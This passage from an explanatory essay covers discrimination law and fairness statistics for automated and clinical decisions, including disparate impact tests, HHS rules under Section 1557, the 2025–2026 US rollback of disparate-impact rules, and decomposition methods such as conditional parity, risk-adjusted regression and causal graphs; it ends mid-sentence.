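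A judge can consider the ten recoveries as part of this weighing. A British court could accept that the scan is the best way to save lives and still ask whether Riverside bears too much of the burden. A judge would be very unlikely to order the hospital to let ten more people die, but might decide differently if the gain were a small saving in staff time. Courts in both systems have also refused to treat saving money as a sufficient aim by itself.

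The two approaches also differ over who must deal with alternatives. The American test requires the claimant to find a better practice, while in Europe alternatives bear on whether the rule is necessary, which the defendant must prove. This difference could decide a case about software, because the hospital and its supplier usually hold the data needed to test another version. The European Court went further in the 1989 Danfoss case, which concerned an opaque pay system. Once the women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

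Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) point out in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that British claimants also do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages them. In Essop v Home Office (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40 percent of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to find the reason. The same principle would help a patient who challenges a model that even its developers cannot fully explain.

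The law doesn't prohibit every unfair criterion. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone. They consider this unfair but lawful in Britain, because poverty and spending habits are not protected characteristics. A discrimination claim would need evidence that the rule also disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or disabled people.

### When the attribute itself may count

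Direct discrimination is much harder to defend. In Britain and the EU, a legitimate aim generally does not excuse it, with age as the main exception. The motive is also irrelevant. In 1985 a British council let people who had reached state pension age use its swimming pool free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay 75 pence while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly by sex. Among 61-year-olds, whether someone had reached pension age depended entirely on sex, and Sargeant and Magnusson call such a criterion an exact proxy. Removing sex from a model's inputs would therefore be no defence if an exact proxy stayed in.

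Sargeant and Magnusson also point out that computer scientists have often deleted protected attributes because they had American law in mind. British law does not prohibit a model from taking account of race or sex as such, and a claimant must show that they were treated less favourably because of their race or sex. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that including the attribute may be lawful if it makes a model more accurate without treating anyone in a protected group worse, although they found no British legal guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions. Allocating a scarce drug or kidney would be a difficult case, because an adjustment that moves one patient up the list moves another down.

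The law often does not accept statistical accuracy alone as a justification. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension plan that took nearly 15 percent more from women's pay than from men's because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the average was true but found the plan unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die before many men. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance in 2011, and insurers in the EU have had to offer men and women equal premiums on new contracts since December 2012. Hinsch would allow predictive relevance to justify worse treatment in automated scoring, but neither court accepted it as a justification for treating men and women differently.

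The exceptions have specific conditions, and a good reason alone may not meet them. The Equality Act permits a service for one sex if only people of that sex need it and the restriction is proportionate, and the official notes to the Act give cervical cancer screening as an example. American employers may sometimes require a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job really depends on it, but Title VII has no such exception for race. Under the US Constitution, a public body that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifying by sex must be substantially related to an important objective, while classifying by age requires only a rational basis. A reason that would justify using age in a public hospital's rule may therefore be too weak to justify using sex or race.

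### What Section 1557 asks of hospitals and insurers

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools" in regulation § 92.210. The preamble, in the Federal Register (2024), defines such a tool as anything, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. This includes AI systems, equations, paper flowcharts and the software insurers use to review whether care is necessary. The rule does not cover billing, patient scheduling or staffing systems that do not affect clinical decisions.

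A general ban on discrimination through these tools took effect in July 2024. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals and insurers have also had two continuing duties since May 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool they find. Neither duty forbids a race or sex input outright. What counts as reasonable depends partly on resources, so HHS would expect more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice.

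The main example from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the race-adjusted equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR) from a blood test. For the same blood result, the equation gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients, so their kidneys had to be in worse condition before they qualified for the same care. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to healthcare organisations, advises that they can switch to the newer equation, which does not use race. If they keep the old one, they must try to ensure that a patient recorded as Black does not lose a referral or a place on a transplant list that the same patient would have received if recorded as non-Black.

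That standard amounts to a swap test, which changes only the patient's stated group and checks whether the answer changes. HHS also suggests testing new software in roughly this way. The test works for a formula that takes race as an input, but not for the letter's other main example, the pulse oximeter, which has no race input to swap. The device estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and can overestimate it in patients with darker skin. HHS suggests that hospitals train staff to look for other signs of respiratory distress.

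The duty to search for risky tools has a similar gap. HHS decided that organisations need not identify every tool that uses a proxy for race or sex, because there are too many possible proxies, but it told them to be careful with known ones. The duty might therefore not cover the commercial tool that used healthcare costs to estimate need, even if the tool's results breached the general ban.

In the Federal Register, HHS called race "highly suspect" as an input but considered age more likely to have a clinical purpose, so a tool that uses age may need little mitigation. The 2025 letter repeats this contrast but does not compare sex with either. Sex still triggers both duties, and a hospital with a sex-specific formula would be wise to keep evidence of why the formula includes sex.

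An insurer accused of discrimination can reply that the treatment it refused was not medically necessary. HHS stated in the Federal Register that it would not redo the medical judgment but would check whether it was genuine, and could demand the criteria or guidelines behind it. A refusal without a basis in clinical evidence or general medical judgment may count as evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. Insurers may often depart from clinical guidelines. In a 2021 study that HHS cites, Lenahan and colleagues examined insurers' step therapy rules, which make patients try a preferred drug before the insurer pays for another. They found that 56 percent of the rules were stricter than the corresponding clinical guidelines and 34 percent were consistent with them.

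A guideline can serve as a defence. But when HHS proposed the rule in 2022, it listed clinical guidelines among the tools it meant to cover, and the final definition is broad enough to include them. A hospital cannot assume that following a guideline makes a race adjustment lawful, because the guideline's adjustment may itself be challenged.

### The US retreat since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He also asked agencies not to enforce disparate-impact rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. In December, the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the effects-based parts of its Title VI regulations, including the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. It argued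 that they were in considerable tension with the statute and the Constitution. The Department of Commerce (2026) made a similar change in April 2026, as did the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June.

HHS announced its own final rule on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect, and the Department of Education (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in the same week. HHS argued that effects-based rules had encouraged hospitals and universities to balance their numbers by race to avoid investigation. This worry has some force, since an organisation that fears any gap in its figures may find a quota easier than a review of its practices. But Griggs did not require a quota. Duke Power could have kept a test that excluded more Black than white applicants if it had shown that the test predicted performance and if nobody had found a better one.

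The change matters more because only agencies could enforce these regulations. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. Other statutes are unaffected. The three-step test remains in Title VII, which only Congress can change, and workers can still sue under Title VII themselves. LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act also still recognises disparate impact.

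The Section 1557 rule remains largely in effect. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity (Tennessee v. Kennedy). The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections. The duties to identify tools that use race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination therefore still applied as of December 2026.

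It is less certain what they still require on race. LeadingAge reads the July changes as limited to Title VI, and HHS did not mention Section 1557 when it announced them. But the Section 1557 rule borrows many of its specific prohibitions from the department's Title VI regulations, so a defendant could argue that the deletions narrow that rule too. A formula that includes race is probably still easier to challenge than one that uses a proxy, because it explicitly treats patients differently by race. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said in July that HHS would not pressure doctors to "sort people by race", which a race-adjusted formula does. A tool that disadvantages Black patients through healthcare costs or another proxy is now harder to challenge under federal law unless someone can prove intent.

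In such cases, HHS will still consider group statistics, together with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. The statistics help only if there is other evidence, and a hospital that bought its software in good faith is unlikely to have left much.

### Judging case by case

None of these legal tests specifies how large a difference has to be or how necessary a practice must be. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) finds that European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and whether the justification is good enough. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality" and concludes that no fixed fairness metric can reproduce it. A developer therefore cannot set a threshold for "appropriate and necessary" and expect every court to accept it.

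They regard the flexibility as deliberate and mostly valuable, since the same gap may matter more when the harm is grave or the group has a history of exclusion. But they also find that courts have rarely used statistical tests, that the tests courts have used contradict one another, and that protection varies across Europe. Software makes these problems more serious. A rejected job applicant might notice an insulting remark or an obviously unfair rule, but someone whom an algorithm ranks too low may never learn that other people fared better. And without a standard, a developer can choose whichever fairness measure makes its system look best.

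Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the same set of statistics in every case about automated decisions. They propose conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after taking chosen factors into account. Judges would still decide whether a gap was justified. This approach seems sensible, because a common measure would let a patient show that a gap needs explaining and make it harder for a hospital to pick whichever statistic makes it look best.

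Somebody would still have to choose the factors, and a bad choice can hide the discrimination a court is looking for. If Duke Power had compared only workers who held diplomas, its figures could have looked fair while the diploma rule kept Black workers out.

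## How much of a difference do allowable factors explain?

Once somebody has chosen the allowable factors, an analyst can calculate how much of a gap they explain. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders developed a way to do this for software that learns from past decisions in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011). Earlier methods for removing discrimination from such software made it accept men and women at the same overall rate. Žliobaitė and colleagues argued that this overcorrects when part of the gap has an acceptable explanation. In a standard set of American census records, for example, women earn less than men on average, but they also work fewer hours, about 36 a week compared with 42 for men. A system that gave both sexes the same average salary would pay men less than women for the same hours.

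Their method divides the whole gap into an explained part and a remainder, which they call "bad" discrimination. For men (m) and women (f), the explained part is

D_explained = Σ [P(e | m) − P(e | f)] × P*(accept | e),

where the sum runs over every value e of the explanatory factor. If the factor is the department a student applies to, P(e | m) is the share of men who apply to department e. P*(accept | e) is the rate at which that department would have admitted everyone if it had treated the sexes alike. Nobody can observe this last rate, so they estimate it as the average of the two actual rates:

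P*(accept | e) = [P(accept | e, m) + P(accept | e, f)] ÷ 2.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a small university with two departments.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 64 (80%) | 14 (70%) |
| B | 20 | 80 | 4 (20%) | 12 (15%) |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 68 (68%) | 26 (26%) |

The gap is 42 percentage points. The average admission rate is 75 percent in department A and 17.5 percent in department B. The explained part is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × 75 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 17.5, or 45 − 10.5 = 34.5 points. The other 7.5 points are unexplained. They arise because each department admitted women at a lower rate than men.

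This division assumes that department is an allowable factor. If it isn't, all 42 points of the gap count as disparity, because the table contains no other factor that could justify them. That would be the right figure if department A had discouraged women from applying, as some Berkeley departments may have done. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that the data can't objectively settle which attributes may serve as explanations, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field.

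### Which rate would have been fair?

Even when everyone agrees that a factor is allowable, the size of the unexplained difference depends on the rate at which each department would have admitted applicants without bias. That might be the men's rate, the women's rate or a rate in between.

| Rate taken as fair | Department A | Department B | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 80% | 20% | 36.0 | 6.0 |
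| Women's rate | 70% | 15% | 33.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 17.5% | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Rate among all applicants | 78% | 16% | 37.2 | 4.8 |

The largest estimate of the disparity is nearly twice the smallest, although all four use the same records and the same allowable factor. Žliobaitė and colleagues defend the average by assuming that men and women within a department are equally capable, and that bias lifts about as many men over the threshold as it pushes women below it. They warn against using the rate among all applicants because it can move the bias from sex to department. Most applicants to department B are women, so their unfairly low acceptance rate lowers the overall rate and makes the department look more selective than it would without the bias. A model that learned this rate would keep penalising everyone who applied there.

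But the average doesn't suit every decision. Under it, department A would admit 75 people instead of 78, and department B 17.5 instead of 16. Changing the totals is no problem for a bank that lends to everyone who qualifies, but a university with a fixed number of places might prefer to keep them as they are. They concede that keeping the totals may be more reasonable for admissions. The assumption of equal ability is also open to doubt, as it was at Berkeley.

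A developer can also use the calculation to decide how much to correct. One technique, local massaging, changes some of the past decisions before the software learns from them. It ranks the applicants in each department and relabels borderline cases until both sexes reach the average rate. In department A, that means relabeling four narrowly accepted men as rejected and one narrowly rejected woman as accepted. The 34.5-point gap in overall admission rates remains. Equalizing the overall rates instead would require at least one department to admit women at a higher rate than men, as long as department A remained easier for men to enter than department B.

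Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the technique on American and Dutch census data. Deleting sex from the American data did not work because the software picked up much of the same pattern from related attributes. Forcing equal overall rates overcorrected when they treated marital status, age or working hours as the explanation. Local massaging removed nearly all the unexplained gap in most of the American tests but did less well on the Dutch data. Accuracy fell by at most 5 percent, and some loss was to be expected because they measured accuracy against the original, biased decisions.

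### Two ways to state what is left over

Conditional parity requires that people who are alike on the allowable factors have equal chances. It fails in both departments, by 10 points in A and 5 in B. In this example, the average of the two gaps is also 7.5 points.

Conditional demographic disparity, the statistic that Wachter and colleagues want courts to see, compares the make-up of the rejected group with that of the accepted group. Demographic disparity for women is their share of the people rejected minus their share of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison within each department, and analysts often combine the results into an average weighted by the number of applicants:

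CDD = Σ (applicants to e ÷ all applicants) × (women's share of those e rejects − women's share of those e accepts).

Across the university, women make up 74 of the 106 people rejected (70 percent) and 26 of the 94 accepted (28 percent), a difference of 42 percentage points. In department A, they are 27 percent of those rejected and 18 percent of those accepted. In department B, the figures are 81 and 75 percent. The weighted average of the differences within the two departments is 7.6 points.

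The two approaches give similar numbers here, but they can differ widely when few people succeed. If a department with equal numbers of male and female applicants admits 1.5 percent of the men and 0.5 percent of the women, the admission rates differ by only one percentage point. But women make up about half of those rejected and only a quarter of those accepted, so their demographic disparity is about 25 points.

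### Factors for the treatment and factors for the outcome

A reason that justifies a gap between groups in the treatment they receive does not necessarily justify a gap in how well they do afterwards. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) explains this with an example about high blood pressure. A health system wants to know why its Black patients are less likely than its white patients to have their blood pressure under control. It follows patients whose systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, is at least 140 at a first visit. At that visit, the doctor decides whether to intensify their medication. Six months later, the system checks whether their pressure is still too high.

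The analyst has to draw up two lists. The first contains the factors that are allowable when measuring the gap in outcomes, and Jackson suggests age and sex. With a standing for a combination of age and sex, the gap is

Σ [P(uncontrolled | Black, a) − P(uncontrolled | white, a)] × P(a),

where P(a) is the share of all the patients, Black and white together, who have that combination. The formula compares the two groups as if they had the same mix of ages and sexes.

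The second list contains the factors that are allowed to influence the doctor's decision. It repeats age and sex and adds the first blood pressure reading and whether the patient has diabetes. Jackson then asks how the gap in outcomes would change if doctors intensified treatment for Black patients as often as they do for white patients who match them on this second list. Education and private insurance are on neither list, so they play no part in defining what is fair. The analyst still needs data on them because they may affect both the treatment and the outcome, which would distort the estimate of the treatment's effect.

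A hypothetical example shows why the second list matters. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients have the same ages, sexes and blood pressure, but 50 of the Black patients and 25 of the white patients have diabetes. Doctors intensify treatment for 80 percent of white patients with diabetes and 40 percent of those without, but for only 60 and 30 percent of the corresponding Black patients. As a result, 50 percent of white patients and 45 percent of Black patients get stronger treatment, a gap of 5 points. If doctors treated Black patients as they treat white patients with the same diabetes status, 60 percent of Black patients would get stronger treatment. The shortfall is 15 points, three times the raw gap, and correcting it would mean treating a larger share of Black patients than white patients.

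If the analyst added insurance to the second list, uninsured Black patients would have to receive only what uninsured white patients receive. Since Black patients are more likely to lack insurance, part of the racial gap would remain after the correction. Jackson considers such an intervention unethical and inequitable.

### Jackson's grounds for allowing a factor

Jackson discusses three grounds for counting a factor as allowable. The first is whether anyone can change it. Researchers usually adjust health outcomes for age and sex because no policy can change these in people who are already alive, so some would say that the resulting differences are not unfair. The objection is that society can often change the effects of an innate trait. For example, doctors now have cancer drugs designed for particular genetic profiles. If a health system could respond to a trait but doesn't, the trait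 is a weak justification for the resulting difference in health.

Jackson applies this to the patients' earlier illnesses. A doctor can no longer prevent a patient's diabetes by the first visit, but guidelines recommend treatment tailored to people who have it. An analyst studying outcomes might therefore leave diabetes off the first list, so that a failure to manage it well counts towards the disparity. There is more reason to adjust for age, because Black patients in this example are typically younger than white ones, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people. Without that adjustment, the age difference would hide some of the gap.

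This advice favours adjusting for a factor when the disadvantaged group is better off on it and not adjusting when the group is worse off. Both choices make the measured disparity larger. That may be right for a study that aims to find every injustice a health system could remedy, but a sceptical reader could still object that the analyst chose the factors by their effect on the result. Analysts would partly answer this objection if they listed the factors and their reasons for choosing them before seeing the results.

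Jackson's second ground is what he calls the social contract. People accept decisions about a good as fair when the criteria reflect shared norms, and in medicine those criteria are clinical. A diagnosis may depend on symptoms and test results, and the choice of treatment may depend on other illnesses that change how well the treatment works. This resembles Walzer's view that the meaning of a good determines how to distribute it, so Dworkin's objection that people disagree about the meaning applies here too. Jackson allows an exception when a researcher wants to examine one of the accepted criteria. Transplant programmes often consider whether a patient will have family or friends to help after surgery. If Black patients reach the waiting list less often partly because of this criterion, a researcher can leave social support out of the allowable factors to study it.

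The third ground is how people will use the figure. Suppose a regulator ranks clinics by their racial gap in blood pressure control without adjusting for how ill their patients were to begin with. Clinics that serve many poor patients with several illnesses will rank badly, and they may start avoiding such patients. Jackson thinks it may be better to adjust for earlier illnesses in such a ranking. It can therefore be consistent to adjust for diabetes when comparing clinics and to count it as part of the disparity when studying the whole health system.

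### Opioid doses under two lists

The two analyses in *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* show how much the choice of allowable factors can matter in practice. The study included 1,748 patients (138 Black, 273 Hispanic and 1,337 white) from three trials of opioid addiction treatment. The trials assigned patients to a drug, but clinicians could adjust the dose. Higher doses of methadone and buprenorphine generally work better, so a lower average dose may mean worse care.

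The first list of allowable factors contained only age and sex, so differences in drug history, mental illness and withdrawal symptoms at the start of the trial counted as part of the disparity. The second list added these factors because a clinician might reasonably consider them when setting a dose. The first analysis therefore measures the overall gap, while the second comes closer to measuring the disparity in clinicians' decisions. The table gives the differences between Black and white patients, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

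| Measure | Age and sex allowable | All recorded factors allowable |
|---|---|---|
| Buprenorphine, week 4 | −2.5 mg (−4.6 to −0.5) | −2.3 mg (−6.2 to 1.6) |
| Methadone, week 4 | −16.7 mg (−30.7 to −2.7) | −13.8 mg (−25.3 to −2.4) |
| Share on a higher dose, week 3 | −19.9 points (−34.4 to −5.4) | −11.5 points (−26.7 to 3.8) |
| Share on a higher dose, week 4 | −16.9 points (−31.9 to −1.9) | −10.6 points (−28.8 to 7.6) |

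The longer list barely changes the gap in average doses. It has more effect on the gap in the share of patients who reached a higher dose (at least 16 milligrams of buprenorphine or 60 milligrams of methadone a day), accounting for about two-fifths of that gap in week 3. Under either list, Hispanic patients received doses similar to or slightly lower than those of white patients.

The researchers conclude that the recorded factors do not fully explain the lower doses for Black patients. The evidence is reasonably good for methadone but weaker for buprenorphine. Only 92 Black patients took buprenorphine, so the estimate with all the factors included is compatible with a gap of six milligrams or no gap. The gap also varied between trials, and the researchers had no data on whether some patients had asked for lower doses.

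The longer list includes the severity of withdrawal symptoms, which clinicians recorded as moderate or severe in 54 percent of white patients taking buprenorphine but only 29 percent of Black patients taking it. Black patients may have had milder symptoms, in which case a lower dose might suit them. But staff may instead have asked them about their symptoms differently or written down less of what they said. Under treatment guidelines, clinicians adjust doses according to withdrawal symptoms, so a clinician who followed the guidelines could carry an earlier error into the dose. An analyst who adjusted for the recorded symptoms would then leave the effect of that error out of the estimated disparity.

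### The control that hides the wrong

Leaving out a factor that legitimately matters causes omitted-variable bias. If department choice is a legitimate factor, reporting that women's chances at the invented university are 42 points lower than men's greatly exaggerates the discrimination. The bias can also understate discrimination. Because the Black patients Jackson describes are younger, leaving out age would make a health system look fairer than it is.

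Included-variable bias comes from adjusting for a factor that should not have been allowed to count. One example is the diploma rule in the Griggs case, which Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn into a small model in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the workers are Black, and half of all workers have a diploma. Experience runs from 0 to 1 and has the same distribution in both racial groups. Only workers with a diploma can be promoted, and their probability of promotion equals their experience.

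Suppose 30 percent of the Black workers and 70 percent of the white workers have diplomas. Average experience is 0.5, so the company promotes 15 percent of Black workers and 35 percent of white workers. An analyst who compares people with the same experience finds this 20-point gap. An analyst who also matches them on diploma status finds no gap, because the company never looks at race. This second analysis describes the company's decisions perfectly but misses what was wrong with them. In the general version of the model, the gap at equal experience is ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma (−0.4 here), and controlling for the diploma always reduces the gap to zero.

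The second comparison correctly shows that the company treated Black and white workers with the same record alike, which matters in a disparate treatment case. In such cases, analysts commonly run a "kitchen-sink" regression, which controls for every recorded factor except obvious stand-ins for race. Jung and colleagues argue that this is generally the wrong tool for disparate impact, where the question is whether those factors should influence the decision as much as they do.

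In the American census data, the relationship attribute appears to explain much of the income gap between men and women, but largely because its values include "husband" and "wife", which indicate a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues also point out that if an analyst keeps adding factors, eventually no two people match on all of them. No comparisons are then possible, and the figures no longer show the discrimination.

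Most factors are at least slightly informative, as Jung and colleagues point out, so they can't be sorted neatly into good and bad ones. Even at Duke Power, a diploma probably predicted job performance a little. Leaving it out of the analysis would ignore that, but controlling for it in the usual way would treat whatever weight the company gave it as justified.

### Adjusting for risk alone

Risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues developed, lets each factor count only as far as it predicts the thing the decision is meant to achieve. They tried it on police records from New York. Officers there may stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk that person, which means patting down the outer clothing, if they think he or she is armed. The records cover 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. The method has three steps:

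1. Use all the recorded information to estimate the risk that each person was carrying a weapon. A model learns this from the people whom officers did frisk, since only their results are known.
2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated risk. In one version, the log-odds of a frisk equal a constant for the person's racial group plus a function of the risk, and the difference between the constants measures the disparity.
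3. Work out how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion.

The researchers built the risk model on the stops from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to the stops from 2010 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The next table gives the odds of being frisked, relative to white people, under four approaches.

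| What the comparison adjusts for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2.0 | About 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | About 2.0 | About 1.6 |

Controlling for every recorded factor removed most of the apparent disparity in frisks, while controlling for the risk that a person had a weapon made it larger than the raw gap. The recorded factors included vague reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some groups than others but which did little to predict whether a person had a weapon. Controlling for every factor treats these reasons as justifying a frisk, whereas controlling for risk counts them only to the extent that they predict a weapon.

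The disparity grew because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for Black people and 1.7 percent for Hispanic people. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often. But frisks hardly depended on risk, since even people with the lowest estimated risk had a more than 40 percent chance of being frisked. The figures also suggest that officers needed less evidence to stop Black and Hispanic people, but the frisk analysis cannot measure this because its records begin with the stop.

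For the third step, the researchers first supposed that officers had seen something the records left out, such as a nervous answer, that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk. The later version of the test assumes a limit on the average error in the risk estimates, and its results are more cautious for some areas. In the precincts where the fewest white people were stopped, Jung and colleagues found that an average error of 0.7 percentage points, nearly half of the average estimated risk for the Black people stopped, might be enough to reverse the disparity. An error of that size could equally mean that the true disparity there is about ten times as large as they estimated.

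### Why not compare mistakes instead?

*Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) argues against error-rate parity, a test an auditor might prefer because it needs no estimate of each person's risk. In the paper's example, a judge decides which defendants to detain before trial. High-risk defendants have a 40 percent chance of breaking the terms of their release, and low-risk defendants have a 10 percent chance. There are two groups of 100 defendants each, with 30 high-risk defendants in the first and 40 in the second. The judge identifies everyone's risk level correctly, detains all the high-risk defendants and releases the rest.

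The judge releases 63 of the 81 defendants in the first group who would have kept to the terms of their release, or 78 percent. In the second group, the judge releases 54 of 78 such defendants, or 69 percent. Such defendants are therefore more likely to be detained if they belong to the second group, even though the judge applies the same rule to everyone. To equalise the rates, the judge would have to detain some people known to be low-risk or release some known to be high-risk. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality: error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the decision rule.

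The example is persuasive about the judge's conduct but less so about the system around the judge, because it takes the difference in risk as given. If the second group contains more high-risk defendants because police have treated its neighbourhoods worse, its harmless members bear the consequences. Hellman suggests that unequal error rates are at least a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reply that anyone who suspects a problem with the risks should study them directly, which seems right as long as someone carries out that study.

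They also applied risk-adjusted regression to about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. In many of the largest police agencies, the gaps remained among people with similar estimated chances of carrying contraband. In several agencies, searching everyone above a set level of risk would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. A claimant needs this kind of alternative at the third step of the American legal test, although an officer at the roadside may not be able to apply a complex model. The researchers do not regard their results as proof of illegal conduct.

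### When the aim or the record is wrong

In risk-adjusted regression, the analyst decides which factors are allowable earlier, by stating what the decision is for instead of judging every variable. Police frisks suit this method because American law permits them only to protect officers from weapons, and the records show whether officers found a weapon. California searches are a little harder because Grossman and colleagues assume that officers search only to find contraband, and would misinterpret a search that had another legitimate purpose.

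Even in New York, one could argue that officers also frisked people to deter them from carrying weapons in high-crime areas, which might justify frisking a low-risk person in one district but not in another. Jung and colleagues tested this by dividing the city's 76 precincts into three groups by the racial make-up of the people stopped, and found broadly similar disparities in each. But adjusting for location can reintroduce included-variable bias. If police commanders chose a harsher policy for some districts because Black people lived there, the adjustment would make the resulting disparity look justified.

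Medicine rarely has a single aim. Doctors try to prolong life, relieve pain and respect what patients want, and they may disagree about the medical criterion itself, as they have over tissue matching for kidneys. Even when there is one clear aim, the method can miss a serious objection. Under the policy of scanning everyone, the invented hospital treats 80 patients from Hillside and 40 from Riverside. Adjusting for the chance of recovery removes the gap, because every patient with clear lungs gets the drug. The adjusted result is a fair measure of how well the policy serves the aim of curing as many people as possible, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital may turn away people whose lungs were scarred by the city's neglect.

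The outcome record can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, but one group has less access to testing, so its medical records show 12 cases per 100 while the other group's show 18. A model that learns from these records will tend to rate the group with less testing as healthier. If a clinic then refers fewer people from that group to a specialist, lower risk will seem to justify the difference. Group differences in the results of the commercial tool that used healthcare costs to estimate need would seem justified for the same reason if the analyst also measured need by costs.

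The third step offers little protection here, because the later sensitivity test allows for errors in the risk of individuals but requires the average risk among the people acted on in each group to match the recorded rate. For frisks, the analyst has to trust the count of weapons found, which is fairly safe unless officers searched some people more thoroughly than others. For a disease, the analyst has to trust the diagnoses, and one who doubts them needs a measure of illness that doesn't depend on who came to the clinic, such as blood tests on a random sample of each group.

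## Can a causal model show which influences are legitimate?

Conditional parity and risk-adjusted regression both compare people on recorded factors, but unlike a causal graph, neither shows how those factors came to differ between groups. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable may directly affect the second. Omitting an arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

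Suppose a heart clinic treats a smaller share of its female patients than of its male patients, and the gap is 15 percentage points. The staff draw a graph with four variables and three paths:

- **Sex → severity → treatment.** Men tend to arrive with worse disease, and doctors treat worse disease more often.
- **Sex → income → treatment.** Women tend to earn less, and patients pay part of the cost.
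- **Sex → treatment.** This arrow covers everything else, such as doctors who take women's chest pain less seriously.

If the effects are additive, the analyst can multiply them along each path. Severe disease raises the chance of treatment by 50 points, and women are 20 points less likely than men to have it, so the path through severity lowers women's treatment rate by 10 points. Low income lowers the chance of treatment by 20 points, and women are 10 points more likely to have a low income, so the path through income lowers their rate by another 2 points. The direct arrow accounts for the remaining 3 points of the gap.

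### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, sort such paths by labelling the variables on them. A resolving variable is an allowable factor that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

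They call a variable a "proxy" if the protected attribute influences it and the analyst thinks it should not affect the decision. Examples include names and the language people speak at home.

A sceptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The table applies both viewpoints to the clinic, with severity as a resolving variable and income as a proxy.

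| Path | Share of the gap | Sceptical default | Benevolent default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through severity | 10 points | Accepted | Accepted |
| Through income | 2 points | Suspect | Suspect |
| Direct | 3 points | Suspect | Accepted |

The verdicts differ on the direct arrow because nobody has labelled any variable on it. A benevolent auditor would object to the arrow only if the staff also marked as a proxy a variable that carries its influence, such as the sex recorded in the patient's file.

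The sceptical default resembles the second step of the Griggs test, where the employer must justify the practice. The benevolent default is closer to HHS's advice that hospitals should be careful with known proxies but need not find them all. If the staff overlook something, a sceptical auditor may condemn a legitimate influence, and a benevolent auditor may pass an illegitimate one. The sceptical default seems safer for an audit, because a false alarm usually leads only to a closer look.

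"Proxy" is a slippery word. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that when people call a postcode a proxy for race, they may mean only that the two are correlated, or they may mean that a model actually uses the postcode in place of race. Kilbertus and colleagues count proxy discrimination only where the proxy makes a difference. A decision R is free of it if

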